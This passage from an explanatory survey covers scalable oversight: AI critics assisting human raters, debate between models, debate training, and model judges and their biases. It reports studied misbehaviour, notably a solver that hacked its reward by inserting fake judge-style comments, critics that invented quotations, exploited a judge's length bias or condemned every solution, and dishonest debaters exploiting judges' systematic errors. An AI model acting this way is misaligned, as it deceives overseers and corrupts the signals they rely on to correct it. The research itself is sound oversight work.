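| The system's verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |

The most complete explanations helped most when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not significantly raise accuracy overall. Quotations without a conclusion helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This matters because critiques usually give a conclusion along with the reasons for it. A critic that showed the lawyer only the two clauses might work better than one that also included an interpretation, at least when the critic is often wrong.

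With quotations, the accuracy of the majority vote on the difficult sentences rose to 84.5%, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that last gain may come from practice, because the researchers let people from the earlier experiments take part again. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably slightly exaggerates the gain from routing.

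The benefit of assistance also did not last. In a later round, more experienced raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full explanation with a verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Routing still worked, giving 90.3% accuracy without any assistance.

If AI raters keep improving, there may eventually be no such difficult sentences that people can help with. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues introduced the work in an online post, and a reader responded with a more general version of this point. The reader argued that a system good at predicting people could predict a review committee's decision, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would first have to check that the predictions were accurate.

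### A test set of known errors

To measure what a critic misses, researchers need outputs with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five sets of worked solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics and graduate-level science, with errors that experts marked or checked. In one of the medical sets, models made all the errors. Researchers can use the solutions to test whether a critic detects that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the actual error. A critic that correctly calls a proof flawed but points to the wrong line would pass the first test and fail the second, as with the poorly explained flags in *Counsel*.

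Deciding whether a critic has named the right error takes judgment, because two experts may place the same error at different steps even when they know the correct answer. *FindTheFlaws* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make this decision, which could have introduced the model's own bias. When the paper appeared in March 2025, leading models already matched or beat cautious estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets, so the datasets are now most useful for experiments with weaker judges. None of the errors came from a model trained to avoid detection, so a critic that does well on them might still miss deliberate deception.

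### Omissions and overall judgments

Critiques can help people find omissions when the source is short. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, most of the model-written criticisms were about something the summary had left out, and the passages were about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. The evidence from larger projects is less encouraging. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted important conditions from the written requirements for software and asked eight models to find behaviour in the code that the requirements no longer mentioned. The best score for identifying the omissions was 0.49 out of 1, by Kimi K3. It rose to 0.56 when the researchers first grouped the code by related behaviour.

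In another part of the study, the models read records of real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. They had to identify the decision the user should have checked. The best score was 0.51, and organising the evidence barely changed it. The test covers only decisions users noticed and complained about, so it does not measure how well the models would find the others.

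Listing a paper's flaws is also different from judging its quality. The AI reviewers of the AI-written research papers had buried important faults among minor ones. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that many of the weaknesses listed in models' reviews come from papers' appendices. Such criticisms may be correct, but a reader has to work out whether they affect the main result.

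The critic's instructions also matter. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a whole paper but did better when told to look for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found the same pattern with two older open models and 145 errors researchers had inserted into papers. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. The models' scores for the papers were consistently higher than human reviewers' scores and only weakly correlated with them.

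Researchers have tested AI feedback for reviewers at a much larger scale. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which a model commented on 20,000 reviews. About 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer, and assessors judged them more informative. These results don't show that the reviewers found more errors or made better decisions. The same paper reports that reviews written with AI help gave slightly higher scores than other reviews of the same papers, but it doesn't show which scores were closer to the papers' true quality.

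### Flaws that nobody in the process can see

Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both author and critic so that the critic could recognize any mistake the author could. But a critic based on the same model as the author is also likely to miss the mistakes the author can't recognize. A critic from another company may miss some of them too.

Codex's reviewer and author are also the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code. But in a separate test with known bugs, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. The bugs in Codex's code may have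 been harder to find. The test used only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not include bugs that both had missed.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Similarly, if the model summarizing the contract and its critic both misread the phrase about liability, the critic won't point out the error, and the lawyer may trust the summary more than she would have without help.

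A critic might also object to the correct account of the clause, citing a plausible but irrelevant foreign case. The lawyer doesn't know the foreign law, so she can't tell this objection from a sound one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. Their raters could check the passage, and CriticGPT's could run the code, so these experiments provide little evidence about raters who can't check. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange, such as a debate, in which models can explain a problem to the rater.

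## Does debate between models help a weaker judge?

When a critic objects to a correct account of the liability clause, the lawyer may not be able to tell that the objection is bad. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner, which gives the critic's opponent an incentive to show her what is wrong with the objection. Debate has helped judges most when the debaters could show them evidence they did not already have. When judges could see everything from the start, debate helped only some of them. Training models to win debates has produced better answers, but also new ways of fooling the judge.

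### One faulty step in a thousand

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One copy can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a model supports its reading of the liability clause with an argument of 1,000 steps, and one step is wrong. At two minutes a step, checking them all would take the lawyer 33 hours. In a debate, the opponent points to the faulty step and she checks only that one. If the step is too hard for her to check, the first debater has to support it with smaller claims, and the opponent attacks one of those. The debaters continue until they disagree about something she can settle, such as whether a ruling contains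 a certain sentence. If every step is sound, any step the opponent attacks will pass the check, and the opponent loses.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge working alone can verify answers to problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply and could be extremely long. But two perfect debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to check the final position.

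Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents chose which pixels to reveal in support of opposing answers. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could pick a misleading pixel but could not change its value, so the judge saw only true pixel values.

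Debate assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A liar has to keep every reply consistent with any fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a version of this assumption as central to debate, and leaves open whether it holds when statements are hard to check or when the debaters are much better at persuasion than the judge is at resisting it.

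The judge also has to be right about the one remaining step. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so widely that the combined result was unreliable.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

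The 1,000-step example depends on the honest debater knowing which step is wrong. But a debater can sometimes know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the argument fails.

A dishonest debater could claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the range where the smallest divisor would have to lie into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but would have to find the divisor to identify the false claim, and no publicly known method can do that in a practical time for well-chosen numbers of this size. An opponent who picks an interval at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. In this case the opponent could show the judge the test instead, but most arguments about contracts or experiments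 have no such shortcut.

Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by siding with an opponent who insists the argument has a flaw somewhere, because an opponent can say that about a sound argument too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it never has to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses one estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator can give the claim about each of the 1,000 intervals a probability of 99.9%, and a prover that doesn't know where the divisor is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

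The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which requires that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate it. If 1,000 independent steps are each 99.99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is 90%. If each is 99.9% likely, the chance is 37%. Hardly anyone could argue convincingly over a difference of 0.09 percentage points, so the protocol is little help in establishing a true conclusion whose only support is such an argument.

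In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of this protocol with trained language models and tested it on reasoning about long texts. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they still report misaligned incentives.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

Early experiments used people as debaters. In 2022, Parrish and others had people argue for opposing answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these short debates did not make judges more accurate.

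Researchers then hid the story from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, explains that the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge quotations that the system verifies as genuine, while the judge sees only the debate. In 2023, Michael and others found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have quoted.

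In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden story, with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. Each argument was the best of 16 drafts. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive. People were better judges than language models in every version.

In these experiments, though, a debater might help just by finding the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. On those tasks, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer the question alone.

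A group at New York University tried to create a wide gap in understanding by using judges who couldn't program. Five of them had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with the help of either a debate or a single adviser. The group dropped the project after two pilots. On easy problems the models argued too poorly for wrong answers to be persuasive, and on harder ones they made mistakes whichever answer they defended. Without persuasive arguments for wrong answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate protects people from them.

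### What debate has to beat

Most of these studies compare debate with a consultant that must defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. This setup imitates a model that nobody can trust, and it is an easy baseline to beat.

Suppose a single adviser persuades the judge 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. With assigned answers, the judge is right in 80% of the cases where the adviser is and in 20% of the others, which averages 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. If that answer is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is

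0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

A judge who always accepted the adviser's answer would be right 90% of the time. If debate produced 75% accuracy, it would look much better than assigned consultancy, equal to open consultancy, and worse than always accepting the adviser's answer.

With debate, the judge would still catch more of the model's errors. If the judge is 75% accurate whichever answer the model prefers, the judge would correct 75% of those errors, compared with 20% in open consultancy and none with deference.

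The newest experiment with human judges doesn't test debate against open consultancy, because its consultant also had assigned answers.

### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. One statement in each pair was true. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more about the subject than most people do, not that they could see a hidden text.

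The experiment had 507 non-expert participants, each in one of five versions. In every version, they first chose the statement they believed.

| What people did next | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related pair of statements | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
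| Read a debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned one adviser with an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is also the result most favorable to debate, but that group started well below chance and would have risen to about 50% by guessing again at random. The four groups that read debates gained ten points on average, which is probably a better estimate of the effect. The adviser increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

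People were right more often when they were confident in their answer after a debate. In the two groups that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident answers made up 27.6% of the total. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which answers to send to an expert, though a quarter of the most confident ones would still be wrong.

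The researchers gave the same debates to language models.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these models already had the facts. That would explain why some models didn't improve, but not why others got worse.

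The paper's title says that people correct their judgments and models don't, which is true of how their judgments changed during the debates. But all the models except Gemma ended up far more accurate than the people. Someone who had skipped the debate and asked Claude Sonnet 4 would have been right 85% of the time. Reading a debate makes sense only if there is reason to doubt that the model will answer honestly. The statements were also simple enough for models to judge, and no domain expert had checked them.

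To imitate judges who start out wrong, Carro and colleagues also instructed the judge models to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these results may partly measure how each model resolves conflicting instructions.

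### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with a baseline called open consultancy, in which a model solves a problem and argues for its solution. In the debate version, a critic then agrees or disagrees with the solution. Neither model had to argue against its own conclusion, and the judge saw the full problem and solution in both versions. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

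If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate without catching any errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the right solutions and one for the wrong ones. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.41.

They also read samples of the judges' responses to see how often a judge had checked the solution for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

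| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
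| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that both held in the first three pairs and both failed in the last two. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the judges often summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

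Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because each pair met both conditions or neither, the data don't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gain, because adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems.

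Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected changed little. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, a model would be rewarded for fewer wrong solutions.

Further rounds of argument added nothing to the gain from a single critique. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. The judge would be useful if the critic were dishonest, but the critics in this experiment had no reward for winning and so had less reason to mislead the judge.

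### How large can the gap be?

To supervise models beyond human ability, debate has to keep working as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that measured this gap with Elo ratings. In its debate experiments, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

Too small a gap between the judge and the debaters is also a problem. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues' own results with model judges look similar. Gemma was perhaps too weak to assess the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps too similar to the debater to learn from it.

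Elasky and colleagues' *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds a maths task and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a threshold of capability. That capability can't be only the ability to solve the problem, because debate improved Gemini 3 Flash's judgments on logic puzzles more than gpt-oss-20B's on programming problems, although Gemini solved only 12.5% of its puzzles by itself and gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems. Gemini could, however, test a proposed rule against the examples.

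Debate helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, even though the gap in knowledge between judge and debaters is probably widest when the judge is a person. One explanation is that these judges lacked facts more than the ability to follow an argument. The lawyer is in the same position if one debater can show her a foreign ruling that settles the liability question. But if the debaters cite two rulings that seem to conflict, and reconciling them takes years of practice in that jurisdiction, more arguments may not help her.

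### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but most experiments have only tested debate between models that were already trained. An early exception is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained debaters on the hidden-story questions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct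 answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection for the judge to read and received a reward of 1 − r.

Without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

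The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than these two points, and for practical purposes they are right, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But part of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate version used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The missing tricks suggest that the critic made a real difference as well.

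When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting it to short answers with no private reasoning, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy to nearly that of debate with the normal judge. But the arguments got worse. Critics invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the question, and solvers answered in capital letters.

They also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This supports the assumption behind debate, at least for maths, but Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during training might not stop so readily.

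### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs of the same project, critics had no word limit. They wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

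Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, observed judge hacking on easier maths problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both debaters, and a small Llama model was the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed at first that the solution was correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

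The solver nevertheless kept improving, and ended up more accurate than one trained on the judge's rewards without a critic. This can happen because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so only differences in reward mattered. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still get more reward on average than wrong ones. The result comes from a single run of each version, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

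Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which always let the critic speak last and rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic therefore gained nothing by admitting that a solution was correct. The critic in the DeepMind experiment had the same incentive. Some of the prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

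Researchers disagree about whether training the critic is useful. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and picking those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but picking the most effective critiques did not clearly improve accuracy further. In the DeepMind project's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's test used only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit, and selecting among finished answers can't produce the new tactics that training does.

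Another DeepMind experiment suggests that the judge was the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with correct labels, and it learned to decide accurately for itself whether solutions were right. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

### Errors that a debater can predict

A judge's random mistakes affect both sides of a debate equally. Predictable ones are more dangerous, because a debater can steer towards them. Suppose a judge reliably gets 1% of simple questions wrong, and a dishonest debater can break its argument down in 100 different ways, each ending in a different simple question. The chance that the judge gets at least one of those questions wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that the institute's own work on debate and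 Anthropic's research agenda both identify such errors as a weak point.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues' own experiments give some support to the jury idea. When they combined people's votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further.

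When panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy in any version. In panels of three, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these panels also had varied personas in their instructions, so the gain may not come from the different models. No one had trained the debaters to exploit the juries, so these experiments did not test the danger that juries are supposed to reduce.

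## Can a model judge stand in for the human rater?

Many of the debate experiments used language models as judges. Developers do the same in ordinary evaluation, because a model judge is faster and cheaper than a person. It can be a good substitute when someone gives it a sound answer to compare against, or when experts check enough of its verdicts to measure its errors. Without either, nobody can tell how often its verdicts are right.

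### How a model judge works

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the task, the output and some instructions. In pointwise judging, it gives one output a score, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it compares two outputs and picks the better one. The prompt may also include a reference or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. For the supply contract, the criteria might be that the summary gives the term, the notice period and the limit on liability.

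Pairwise judges often favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. Pointwise judging, which scores each output separately, avoids the problem but seems less accurate. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on five datasets in which people had picked the better of two answers. The models matched the human choice 72.3% of the time when they compared the answers directly, and 67.8% when they scored each one separately.

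### What a reference adds

Shi and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, write a reference for each question. They told the judges to use it to check facts and as an example of a successful answer. The 11 judges' average accuracy rose to 79.1%. Part of this gain came from better instructions, since the judges averaged 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference. References alone did little, since the judges averaged 74.0% with an older prompt that supplied the same references but less guidance.

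The weakest judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% with the researchers' own prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o gained less than one point from references it had written.

To help stronger judges, people corrected some of GPT-4o's references. The researchers tested these on one dataset, which contains answers designed to mislead judges.

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's reference | Reference corrected by people |
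|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

People made the corrected references by editing a model's drafts, although the paper's abstract calls them "human-written". The results therefore support having experts correct a strong model's answer more than having them write one from scratch. The extra gain from the corrections is under two points for every judge, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

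A judge with a reference can also repeat ROUGE's mistakes. Shi and colleagues' main prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so a judge that followed it strictly would mark down the summary with the correct sentence about renewal. In another version, they told judges to pick whichever answer was closer to the reference. This helped the 11 weaker judges, which reached 77.7%, but GPT-4o fell from 86.8% without a reference to 84.6%. Matching a reference seems to help a judge that is less capable than the reference's author and to hurt one that is equally capable.

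*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for short factual answers. Judges tend to give too much credit to wrong answers when they have no reference, but when they rely only on a reference, they give low scores to correct answers that it omits.

References also improved training. Shi and colleagues had a small Llama model write five answers to each of 60,000 instructions, compare every pair of answers, and learn from the best and worst. After training with references from DeepSeek-V3, the model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. It scored 67.5 when it had judged without references, and 56.4 when ROUGE had replaced it as the judge. However, a version of GPT-4 decided the AlpacaEval comparisons, so these gains reflect another model judge's preferences.

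### Familiar writing and shared mistakes

Models recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. This bias may have affected OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, reports that later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. If so, using another company's model as the judge may not remove the bias, because much of the same writing would be familiar to a model with similar training data.

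Judges have other preferences that a writer can exploit. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists studies in which judges favoured answers that were longer, well formatted or free of expressions of uncertainty. Because of the last preference, a summary of the liability clause that calls the company's liability "capped" might beat one that calls it "probably unlimited, depending on how the foreign courts read the phrase", even though the cautious summary is right.

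A judge that can't answer a question itself must rely mostly on such features, unless it can test the answer another way. Weak judges improved greatly when given references, which suggests that missing knowledge caused many of their errors. But a model can sometimes test an answer it couldn't have produced, as Gemini 3 Flash did with logic puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiment. A judge that doesn't know the foreign case law has no such test.

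Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) argues that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens any system in which one model checks another. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and a panel decides by majority vote. The table shows the panel's accuracy when all mistakes are independent, and when half of each judge's mistakes fall on the same 10% of items.

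| Number of judges | All mistakes independent | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Mixed panels can still be useful. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. But when nine judges agree, a developer can't tell whether the item is easy or one of the 10% that they all get wrong.

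A judge's consistency is equally uninformative. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's α, a standard measure of how closely the items in a test correlate with one another. A judge could therefore look more reliable because its mistakes follow a pattern.

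### Why agreement with people is the wrong test

Researchers usually validate a model judge by measuring how often its verdicts match those of human raters. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that the verdicts of strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. This test is reasonable while the raters are more accurate than the judge, but once the judge is more accurate, a disagreement may mean that the rater is wrong.

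Suppose a rater picks the better of two outputs with probability r and a judge does so with probability j. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

jr + (1 − j)(1 − r).

If the rater is right 75% of the time (r = 0.75), even a perfect judge agrees with the rater only 75% of the time. Agreement would still rank judges correctly if their mistakes were independent of the rater's, because each extra point of accuracy would add half a point of agreement. But judges that share the rater's mistakes get higher agreement than their accuracy warrants.

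| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with raters who are right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 75% |
| Strong, with independent mistakes | 95% | 72.5% |
| Weaker, wrong only where the raters are wrong | 80% | 95% |
| Copies the raters | 75% | 100% |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would pick the least accurate of the four, and one who trained a judge on the raters' choices would push it towards the bottom row.

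The cases where the judge and the rater disagree are more informative than the agreement rate. If the company's lawyer and a model judge disagree about 50 summaries, a specialist in the foreign law could decide who was right about each one. This can show that the judge is better than the lawyer, but it can't reveal errors both missed. To find those, the specialist also has to check some summaries they agreed on.

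### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key and no specialist whose judgment is final. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to test defences against attacks that look nothing like those in the existing test set. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

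Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which such a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they used each proposal in at most ten pairs. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. This estimate often uses scores from different people for the two proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same additional researcher had scored both proposals.

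The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce, even though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the original question. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, with instructions not to focus on this, but the models often did anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

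Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and did better with more reasoning. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for the human side, since researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total.

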